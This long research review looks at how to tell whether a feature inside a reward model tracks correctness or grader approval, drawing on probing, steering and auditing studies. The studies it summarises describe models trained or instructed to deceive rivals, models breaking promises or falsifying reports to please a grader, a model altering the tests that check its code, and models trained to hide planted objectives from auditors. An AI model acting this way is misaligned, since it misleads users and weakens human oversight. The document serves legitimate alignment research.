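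## A game in which the truth and the expected answer come apart

Preference data contain few answers on which correctness and approval are known to differ, and people have to find them one at a time. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) avoids this problem with an invented game in which the researcher always knows both the true answer and the expected one, though the players are language models rather than reward models.

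A system prompt tells the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1. Two trials that differ only in who is asking have these labels:

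| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (the secret bit) | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for the prescribed answer | K | L |

The code changes, so a probe can't find the secret bit just by detecting which letter the model is about to write. The model's actual answer is a fourth label, which differs from the prescribed answer only when the model makes a mistake.

### One probe with two names

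Suppose a researcher fits a probe on ally trials and labels each trial with the secret bit. A colleague who wants a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same activations and the same ones and zeros, because the two labels are equal on every ally trial. Both would get the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two candidate labels *perfect aliasing*. Testing the probe on more ally trials can't show which name is right, because the labels agree there too.

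On rival trials the labels are opposites, and this fixes how the probe's two scores are related. Let s₁ be its reading on a random rival trial where the secret bit is 1, and s₀ its reading on one where the bit is 0. Counting ties as half, its AUROC as a truth probe is:

AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

When the secret bit is 1, the prescribed answer to a rival is 0, so positives and negatives change places:

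AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) + P(s₁ = s₀), where s₁ and s₀ are its readings on a random trial with bit 1 and a random trial with bit 0. This sum is 1 because exactly one of the three cases must occur. For instance, if the readings are 0.2 and 0.4 on two trials with bit 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 on two with bit 0, the bit-1 trial has the higher reading in one pair out of four, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

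Researchers have proposed truth probes as lie detectors. Jayabahu argues that a score below 0.5 on a deceptive model doesn't by itself show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. One would expect the same low score from a probe that tracks the prescribed answer in a network that still represents the truth. Jayabahu cites two studies that report scores of about 0.37, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused them.

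### What the probes did on rival trials

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train some models to play the game and simply instructed others to deceive rivals. Under the original rewards, a model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for misleading a rival, and lost 1 point for misleading an ally and 2 for telling a rival the truth. If allies and rivals are equally common, a model that always tells the truth averages −0.5 points, one that always lies averages 0.25, and one that plays as intended averages 1.25.

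For each model, two probes were trained to predict the secret bit, one on ally trials only and the other on both ally and rival trials. The table shows their final-layer AUROCs for truth on new rival trials.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained (average of 3 runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
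| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with revised rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, the probe fitted on allies ranked nearly every pair of rival trials in the order that matched the prescribed answer instead of the truth. The second probe ranked every pair correctly, so the secret bit could still be read from the same activations.

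Mistral-7B is an exception. It had learned to give every rival the same value regardless of the secret bit, so the value was false about half the time. Its ally-fitted probe followed the truth on rival trials, although the labels used to fit it were as ambiguous as those in the other rows. When two properties are perfectly aliased, the fitting data can't determine which one the probe should be named after, but the probe may still track the truth.

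The result also depends on the layer. In one of the Gemma training runs, the ally-fitted probe still ranked rival trials by truth in the middle layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27 of 42. Probes in the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues showed a similar change between middle and later layers.

In four trained models, the final-layer direction of the probe fitted on both kinds of trial was 54 to 58 degrees from that of the first probe. Fitting on both kinds therefore did not just reverse the first probe in these models. A reversed probe would point 180 degrees from the original, and it would rank rival trials correctly but ally trials backwards.

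The second probe was trained on 700 examples and the first on about 350, so the larger training set may explain some of the improvement. Jayabahu didn't repeat the test with equal numbers. This difference in size doesn't affect the finding that the bit was readable.

### Refitting a probe and freezing it

A second experiment produced two probes that were both perfect on ally trials and almost opposite on rival trials. Jayabahu prompted Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals, without changing its weights. This version had no letter code, so the model answered with the digit itself.

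Jayabahu fitted one probe under a reference wording and applied it unchanged to the other 14, and its AUROCs for truth on rival trials were all between 0.875 and 1.000. Fitting a new probe for each wording, on ally trials with that wording, gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. Given the single probe's results, the low scores in this second test don't show that certain instructions make the model hide the truth.

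The largest difference came under one wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The model's behaviour doesn't explain such differences well. Under two of the wordings, the model deceived rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3 and 80.5 percent, yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

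This matters to a developer who fits a new correctness probe to each version of a reward model. If the probe does worse on the latest version, the network may have changed, or the fitting procedure may have found a different direction. Applying an old probe unchanged to the new version helps distinguish the two, but an old probe can fail too. When Jayabahu applied a probe from the original game to a version in which a model had to work out the bit itself, the probe's score fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000.

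### When the prompt doesn't state the answer

The most serious limit of the main result is that the secret bit is in the prompt. A probe that recovers it may be reading a stored copy of the input, which is much easier than detecting a fact the model has worked out. A correctness feature would have to represent a fact the model has worked out, because a reward model's input doesn't indicate which answer is right.

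Jayabahu tested this with prompts that imply the bit without stating it. One prompt describes 74 items in queue P and 21 in queue Q, and defines the bit as 1 if P has fewer items than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use "more than" instead, so finding the bit requires knowing both which number is larger and which rule applies.

In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe for the bit, fitted on both kinds of trial, was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. In the original game, the bit was readable by layer 4. Separate probes could already identify the larger number and the rule at layers 8 and 16, where the bit was still unreadable. This suggests that the network, not the probe, compared the two facts, and that it did so in its middle layers. A probe fitted on two of the four question formats also scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onward.

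But this model played badly, telling allies the truth on 73 percent of trials and deceiving rivals on 55 percent. Three attempts to train a model to play this version by reinforcement learning failed. So there is no example yet of a reliably deceptive model in which a probe recovers a truth that the model had to infer.

Jayabahu also tested whether the probe directions affect the model's answers, by adding each direction to the activations in different amounts. In the original game with the instructed Gemma model, adding the direction fitted on ally trials at layer 32 varied the rate of truthful answers from 16 to 93 percent on rival trials where the bit was 1. The direction fitted on both kinds of trial, which was the better measure of truth, varied it only from 37 to 52 percent. In the trained Gemma model, this second direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

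Neither effect proves that the model uses a representation of truth. Every trial received the same push, so the model may just have become more likely to answer "1", which is the truthful answer when the bit is 1.

### What would play the part of the rival

For a reward model, the answers that graders judged correctly correspond to ally trials, and the ones they misjudged to rival trials. If graders can only mark an answer "right" or "wrong", correctness and approval are opposites on every misjudged answer, so the two AUROCs again add up to 1. For example, if a probe fitted on correctly judged answers had an AUROC of 0.1 for correctness on the misjudged ones, its AUROC for approval on them would be 0.9.

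Jayabahu set the secret bit on every trial and so already knew the truth, but a developer needs a person or tool that can show where the graders went wrong. The most useful cases would be answers that graders approved and that later turned out to be wrong, such as a program that passed review and then crashed, or a proof in which another mathematician found a gap. The developer could compare these with approved answers that were right. Graders approved every answer in this comparison, so a feature that tracked only the verdict would have an AUROC of 0.5, while a correctness feature would do better.

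Such mistakes are not rare. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators working under time limits misjudged 31.3 percent of a language model's programs before RLHF and 45.7 percent afterwards. On questions about a story, the error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent. But critics later found that many of the shortened passages in the story experiment didn't contain the answer. The programs are more suitable cases, also because a tester can check them by running the code.

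Researchers can also create the mistakes themselves. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) took pairs of long factual answers, put one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, into one answer of each pair, and corrected any obvious errors in the other. Three annotators then compared the answers. They called 18 percent of the comparisons ties. In the rest, they preferred the answer without planted errors 76.83 percent of the time and the answer with them about 23 percent of the time. These pairs could test a reward-model feature, but only for mistakes that the people planting them understand.

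How many answers a tester has to examine depends on how often the graders are right. Jayabahu gives a rule for a related design. If two labels agree on a share p of the examples, and a test needs at least n disagreements, the tester needs at least

N = n / (1 − p)

examples. With n = 25, that is 500 answers if the graders are right 95 percent of the time and 2,500 if they are right 99 percent of the time. If they are never wrong, no number is enough. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee a reliable result, since the 25 mistakes might all be of one kind. Someone also has to check the answers by a better method than the graders used, whether by expert review or by machine.

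This test is needed even when the labels are improved. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice questions that were all labeled correctly but included an annotation that reliably marked the right option. When the annotation later marked a wrong option, the models almost always chose it. Without any annotation, they still answered 72 to 78 percent of the questions correctly on average. Their reliance on the annotation became visible only when the annotation and the right answer differed.

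### Teaching a model what its grader wants

If a tester can't find enough cases where the grader and the intended goal disagree, they can instead change what the model believes about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this method to study how much the behaviour of language models trained by reinforcement learning depends on what they believe their grader rewards. This joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, calls that dependence *reward-seeking*.

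The researchers started with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They generated thousands of articles, memos and transcripts about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one style, and trained the model further on them. The documents describe only what the grader rewards, not how a model behaves, so the model has no example to imitate.

Teaching the model about the grader alone gave ambiguous results. If the model learns that its grader likes double quotation marks and begins to use them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader an opponent, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, and trained two copies of the model:

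1. In the first copy's documents, the grader wants double quotation marks and the users want single ones.
2. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round.

The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use double quotation marks:

Grader gap = rate when the grader wants them − rate when the users want them

If the rates were 80 and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. For most comparisons the researchers first converted the rates to log-odds, since a rate already close to 0 or 100 percent can't move much further.

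Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom the version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, its results slightly favoured the grader over the users for the version trained to please users. They attribute this to that version's training, noting that the original model already favoured the grader.

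They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest stage to the latest against every opponent. Comparisons that left out the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less.

A further experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model could finish a programming task only with a restricted tool, and to get access it had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

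| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, whether the model kept its word depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The method also detected training that rewards cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to alter the tests meant to check its programs. For one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points in this version and 33 in the original model. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap from 2 to 15 points.

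Later stages of o3 might show larger gaps only because they recall the documents more often, and their reasoning does mention the documents more. The gap still grew when Højmark and colleagues kept only the responses that recalled the preferences correctly, but this left very few responses from the early stages. The evidence of growth also comes from one training run, and the method assumes that the extra documents change little besides the model's beliefs about the grader.

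These results concern behaviour, so they don't identify a feature inside the network. A model that breaks a promise in order to please its grader may still accurately represent the promise and the fact that it broke it. The style experiments distinguish the grader's wishes from other people's wishes but not from correctness, because neither kind of quotation mark is correct.

The design could still be adapted to test a feature in a reward model. Researchers could train one copy of the model on documents in which graders accept a false claim and specialists reject it, and a second copy on documents in which specialists accept the claim and graders reject it. A feature for the graders' approval should have a higher value for the claim in the first copy than in the second, while a correctness feature should stay low in both. If the value were higher in the second copy, the feature might be tracking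 what specialists accept. The researchers would have to choose a claim they knew to be false.

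## Looking for a model of the grader inside the network

Correctness and predicted approval can match on every answer in a test and still come from different calculations. A network has to compare the code with the task to determine whether a program is correct, but to predict whether a grader will approve it, the network may also have to estimate what the grader will notice and believe. A researcher could look for that estimate inside the network and check whether the supposed correctness feature depends on it.

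In an invented reward model, let c be 1 if a program is right and 0 if it is faulty, and let n be 1 if the grader would notice a fault and 0 if not. Predicted approval is then:

a = 1 − n(1 − c)

| Program | c | n | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Has a fault the grader would notice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has a fault the grader would miss | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the researcher artificially changes n from 1 to 0 while the network reads a program with an obvious fault. Predicted approval rises from 0 to 1, but correctness stays at 0. The researcher can therefore distinguish the two names using an easy program, without finding a case where the graders made a mistake.

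However, a real reward model may contain nothing like n. It can predict some verdicts with simple rules that require no model of anyone's beliefs, such as lowering the score of every answer with a web link. The feature may therefore still track approval through such rules even if a researcher finds no model of the grader.

### Penalties for simulating the grader

Researchers developed many ideas of this kind for the diamond-in-the-vault problem, in which a reporter might either translate the predictor's knowledge or simulate what a person would believe. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for methods that would favour a reporter that translates. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. For each main type of proposal, it described a possible case in which the method would fail.

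One type of penalty relies on the fact that a human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning. The simulator should therefore be easy to adapt to predict other things about people, such as how unsure they will be or what they would guess on questions too hard to include in the training data. Developers could train a second model to make these predictions from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter if the second model succeeds.

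The counterexample is a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers as an ordinary one but through calculations that are useless for any other task. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, the scrambled simulator may still be simpler than the translator, in which case training would favor it.

This counterexample is less of a problem for someone inspecting a finished reward model. Ordinary preference training does not penalize a network for modelling graders, so it does not push the network to scramble its model of them. Developers could apply the penalty only to a probe or a feature, not to the reward model's score, because the score is supposed to predict graders' judgments.

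Christiano and colleagues thought the penalty on computing time was more promising than one on complexity, but it helps only if the training questions make simulation slow. Very hard questions don't guarantee this. Both reporters might fail on an encrypted message, for example, which would give the translator no advantage.

They also proposed penalizing reporters that rely on "downstream" variables, which the predictor calculates late, with the predicted video last. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has calculated it, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has calculated whether the video will show the rip.

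The predictor can also infer what people will believe before it infers whether the diamond is safe. Suppose a robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe so. It would finish before the honest reporter.

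A reward model could similarly detect a confident tone, and predict approval from it, in earlier layers than those where it checks the argument. In some language models, probes tracked the truth in the middle layers and the expected answer in later ones. The robber case is a reason not to assume that this order always holds, and not to name a feature by its layer.

Some entrants suggested compressing the predictor's state so that the reporter could still answer questions but could not work out what people would see. The Alignment Research Center replied that the most compact summary might describe only what a person would believe. In practice, it expected the best compression to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

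Another entrant proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose that in a series of thefts, the robber puts up the screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator reports every theft. The simulator reports each theft until the screen goes up too fast to see, then reports that the diamond is safe. Penalizing abrupt changes during training fails if small changes in the predictor's activations represent large changes in the world, just as inserting "not" into a sentence changes few words but reverses the meaning.

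The series of thefts still suggests a way to test whether a feature tracks approval or correctness. A researcher could take a program with an obvious fault and hide the fault a little better in each version. An approval feature should jump at about the point where graders stop noticing the fault, while a correctness feature should stay low throughout.

### What an intervention can establish

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three questions that researchers often confuse, using a model's refusals as their example:

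1. *Association:* can someone predict from the activations whether the model will refuse?
2. *Intervention:* does changing the activations change how often it refuses?
3. *Counterfactual:* on one particular prompt where the model complied with a harmful request, would a certain change have made it refuse?

Answering one question doesn't answer the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

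Researchers can use a probe to test whether a model's activations are associated with correctness, and steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, to test the effect of changing them. If steering reliably makes a model more polite, the researcher has found what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle" for politeness. But the model may not normally use that direction to determine how polite its output is, and the direction may also affect other things. The name "politeness" would be better supported if the direction worked on new kinds of text, affected little else, and combined with the model's other calculations as the name predicts.

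We can make a prediction of this last kind about the invented reward model. Lowering n should raise predicted approval for programs with faults the grader would notice, leave it unchanged for correct programs, and leave the correctness feature unchanged for both. Few other names for n would fit all three results, while far more would fit a rise in the score alone.

If the output stays the same when the researcher changes n, the network may have another way to compute it. An intervention can show that changing one component is enough to change an output, but not that the network has no other way to produce that output.

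One prize entry proposed making interventions part of training. A person would ask what else would be true if one answer had been different. The system would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changed that answer, and the person would check whether the remaining answers fitted. The Alignment Research Center imagined a reporter that passes this test by monitoring one part of the state as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If an intervention has changed the signal, it treats the change as a description of the hypothetical case and simulates what a person would say about that case. It would be surprising to find such a reporter in a network that nobody had trained on this test, but the example shows that sensible responses to interventions don't guarantee honest reporting.

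### The grader feature needs a name too

Researchers who change n have to know that it represents what the grader would notice. This raises the same circularity problem, because they name grader features from examples, just as they name correctness features.

There is good evidence that language models represent graders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always put into words. This awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment. When Anthropic steered against it, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. This doesn't show that a reward model represents the people who supplied its labels, but developers build reward models from language models, so a reward model may do so too.

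The choice of examples affects what such a feature means. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives an "evaluation awareness" direction in six open-weight models from pairs of prompts that describe the model's conversation partner as a real user in one and an AI evaluator in the other. The two partners differ both in whether they are evaluators and in whether they are AIs, so "talking to a machine" would also fit the direction. Prompts about a human evaluator and an AI customer could distinguish between the two names.

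Steering may not show which of two rival names fits a feature. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) took directions from a sparse autoencoder and added them to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model. Features related to sycophancy and to scheming raised the model's awareness of being evaluated by similar amounts, so the increase alone could not show which kind of feature had caused it. The steering results in the secret-bit game were similarly ambiguous.

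A grader feature is still easier to name than a correctness feature. A researcher can check whether n represents what graders notice by asking them what they noticed, even when a program is too complicated for them to judge.

### Asking graders about answers they can't check

When graders can't follow a proof, their verdicts are poor evidence about the proof but still show directly what they approve. This offers a partial way out of the circularity argument, though the reasoning is this report's own and not a published result. A researcher can record graders' verdicts on some hard answers and compare them with a feature. If the feature differs from the verdicts much more often than an estimate of approval should, "predicted approval" is the wrong name for it. The researcher can conclude this without knowing which answers are right.

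Even a true estimate of approval will sometimes be wrong, so the researcher needs a standard for comparison. The reward model's score can serve as one, because training fits it to approval. Suppose graders approve 120 of 200 hard proofs and reject 80:

| Reading | High on approved proofs | High on rejected proofs | Matches the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 105 of 120 | 15 of 80 | 170 of 200 |
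| Supposed correctness feature | 60 of 120 | 30 of 80 | 110 of 200 |

The score shows that the network contains enough information to match 85 percent of the verdicts. A feature that estimated approval equally well would miss 30 verdicts, give or take 5, but this one misses 90. If a high value means "right" and a low one means "wrong", then either the feature's value or the graders' verdict must be incorrect for each of those 90 proofs.

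These numbers would fit a correctness feature. If the graders were right about 60 percent of the proofs and the feature about 90 percent, with independent errors, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent, or 116 proofs. But the numbers also nearly fit a feature that has stopped working. Random values that were high equally often would match about 98 verdicts, and the difference between 98 and 110 could easily be chance. The departure counts against "predicted approval" without establishing "correctness", because it has several other possible explanations:

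| What the feature might be | How to check |
|---|---|
| Noise on hard answers | Reword each answer without changing its content, and see whether the feature keeps its value |
| A poorer estimate of approval than the score | See whether its misses cluster where graders disagree with each other |
| One ingredient of approval, such as length or formal notation | Change only that ingredient |
| Approval by other people, such as the original annotators or specialists | Ask those people |
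| The verdict graders would reach with more time | Give them more time |
| The network's own opinion of the answer, right or wrong | Find answers on which that opinion is known to be mistaken |

Only the last check requires knowing the truth; the others are ordinary experiments. A feature that passed them all would be a much better candidate for the name "correctness" than one that passed only a test on easy answers.

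The method works only for graders who exist. Nobody can ask the best-informed human possible to judge a proof, so no test of this kind can rule out naming the feature after that person's verdicts. The researcher also has to reproduce the conditions of the original grading, because a feature that tracks hurried verdicts could disagree with careful ones.

If the feature instead matched the graders on 168 of the 200 proofs, and the graders were known to do little better than chance on such proofs, "predicted approval" would be the more likely name.

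### Separating what graders value from what they believe

If researchers knew what a grader believed about an answer, they could learn what the grader wants even from mistaken verdicts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically. One of its examples is a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. The evaluators approved because they believed the hand was holding the ball, so their approval is evidence that they value grasping rather than a hand in front of a ball.

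Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a list of features, each with a strength and a value to the evaluator:

True worth = Σ (actual strength of each feature) × (its value)

Feedback = Σ (strength the evaluator believes it has) × (its value)

For "correctness" in a mathematical proof, the actual and believed strengths correspond to the two rival names, correctness and approval.

In another of their examples, an evaluator gives a working program 1 point without noticing its security vulnerability. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any program, the feedback is consistent with any value for vulnerabilities, such as −5 or +5, and a system that learns from it might conclude that they are desirable.

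Another working program might have a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, and get −4. The evaluator therefore values a vulnerability at −5, the difference between the two ratings. By the evaluator's own standards, the first program is also worth −4, although it got 1. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true worth of every behaviour if each actual combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believes they have seen.

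The calculation requires someone to know that the first program has a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it. It recovers what evaluators care about but doesn't determine whether a given program is secure. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, and suggest using the internal representations of large pretrained models for both the actual and believed strengths of features. The researcher then wouldn't have to name each feature if a linear map could translate the network's features into the evaluator's, but would still need to separate the network's representation of the program from its representation of what the evaluator believes about it. The work is theoretical, with no experiments.

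### Training with descriptions of the grader

Some prize entries proposed training on a sequence of increasingly careful graders, but the Alignment Research Center objected that this leads back to the regress of better graders. Showing people additional sensors that the model never has to predict in training has a similar weakness. According to the Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the model could predict those readings anyway and simulate a person who sees them all.

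Developers could instead tell the model which grader supplied each label. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests this by describing the evaluator in each prompt, and proposes asking the deployed model for an ideal evaluator's answer.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on political answers written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked for answers that an unbiased evaluator would accept. In another, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, and a more suggestible evaluator gave a larger reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. Suggestibility ranged from 33 to 100 percent in training and was 0 percent in the test.

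| Version of the model | Even-handed political answers | Wrongly accepted sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without descriptions | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with matching descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Matching descriptions helped in both experiments and shuffled ones didn't, so the benefit came from their content and not just from a longer prompt. The method was unreliable on sums, where the model learned to follow the description in six of nine training runs and kept agreeing with the user in the other three. On politics, the descriptions reduced the damage from biased data, but the model was most even-handed before any of this training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged even-handedness, and a related model had written the training answers, so the researchers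 treat those results as evidence only of the effect's direction.

The reward for sums also makes the test easier than it looks. When the user is wrong, saying so earns 1 point, while agreeing earns s, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. The honest answer therefore earned more with about half of the training evaluators. The strict evaluator in the test required the same behaviour as those evaluators, so the model didn't have to discover a standard absent from its training. For the version trained without a description, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as objecting, which may be why that version hardly changed.

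The harder case is an evaluator whose judgements are better than any in the data. A model may use the description as evidence about who will actually do the grading, and discount an ideal evaluator as implausible. The researchers expect it to accept the description to some extent but say they are uncertain. The Alignment Research Center raised a similar worry about hypothetical sensors. A model asked for the reading of a sensor that nobody built may infer only that someone typed in a false description.

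Training of this kind could also help researchers name a feature in a reward model. A researcher could show the model the same proof twice, once with a description of a suggestible evaluator and once with a description of a strict evaluator. A feature for approval by the described evaluator should change in value, while a correctness feature should not. The researcher doesn't need to know whether the proof is right. But a feature for length would also stay the same, as would a feature for approval by an ordinary annotator whom the prompt doesn't mention.

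## Labels from planted objectives, experts and machine checkers

To show that a feature tracks correctness and not ordinary annotators' approval, researchers need labels that don't come from those annotators. They can build a model with a known fault, so they know what they trained it to do. They can also have experts check the verdicts of weaker graders. Or they can use a machine to run a program or check a proof, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true.

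### A model trained to please reward models

In 2025, Anthropic ran an *auditing game*, which Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The organisers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in reward models, and four teams tried to discover it. The model's answers included whatever it had learned reward models favour, whether or not this helped the user.

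Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. A "model organism" is a model to which researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study it. The training had three stages:

1. The model read artificial documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to these documents, reward models favour answers that recommend films, urge people to vote or write whole numbers with decimal points.
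2. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many of the relevant biases each answer exploited, and trained the model to prefer answers with high counts. They removed all examples involving five of the biases.
3. They trained the model to conceal its objective when questioned.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five withheld biases more often, although it had learned about them only from the documents and no example had rewarded it for exploiting them. This increase makes sense if the model had learned to do whatever reward models favour, but there would be little reason to expect it if the model had learned 46 separate habits from the other biases. Its objective was therefore a kind of predicted approval, with a reward model as the grader.

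The third stage also worked. An automated questioner almost never got the model to mention the biases, even when the researchers told the questioner what to look for.

### How the teams searched

Three of the four teams in the original game found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Marks and colleagues reported that the model sometimes revealed the objective when it had to write the user's next message (1.2 percent of samples) or continue a text about a strangely behaving assistant (11.4 percent). Teams also checked which features of a sparse autoencoder were active.

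People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replaced the teams. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and a system that pooled many agents' findings found it in 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. They work well together because an auditor who notices a strange habit can search the training documents for an explanation. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not be representative.

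### A feature whose name could be checked

In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a public autoencoder that had never processed the documents about biases. They summed each feature's activation at the start of the model's answers and looked at the 20 most active features. Feature 30277 was active where the model gave a country's population in parentheses, added a needless decimal point, recommended a film or told the user to vote. It was also active on the training documents that described these biases.

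The name "exploiting a reward-model bias" is much easier to check than "correctness" because the researchers had a list of the biases, which they wouldn't have for an ordinary model. Anyone can see that "July has 31.0 days" contains a needless decimal point, even if they know nothing about the subject.

The name fits the feature only after this training. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology. "Out-of-place remark" is also a plausible name, because film recommendations and needless decimals are both out of place. A researcher could test this by inserting irrelevant remarks about something not on the list, such as lighthouses. A feature for exploiting the biases should respond weakly to these remarks. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game with their model, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

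Researchers could plant a kind of approval in a reward model in the same way, for example by labeling every proof that cites a famous theorem as good, even where the theorem doesn't apply. They would then know exactly on which answers correctness and the trained approval differ, and could test whether a method of naming features distinguishes the two. This hardly extends the evaluator's horizon, because people can only plant errors that they understand. But if the method finds the right name in nine planted models out of ten, researchers have more reason to trust it on a model whose objective is unknown, provided that planted objectives resemble learned ones.

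### Larger tests in 2026

*AuditBench* replaced the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, excessive deference to users or a hidden preference for Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two methods of teaching concealment. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses about the behaviour.

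With conversation alone, one of the agent's guesses was right in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which generated many different openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Autoencoder features helped little with any of the four kinds of model.

The one clear exception involved models that were sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts without the autoencoder and in 8 of 16 with it, because features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. With either of two tools that don't use the model's internals, the agent found it in 15 of 16 attempts.

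In another case, the features were relevant but the agent didn't draw the right conclusion. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The description matched the text the model was processing but didn't mention cheating. Similarly, the label "checks the reasoning" could match the topic of a text without showing whether the reward model detects mistakes.

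*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test of whether Anthropic's usual pre-release checks would catch a model trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two harmless models. This was an easier task than the original game because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

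### Whether planted goals resemble learned ones

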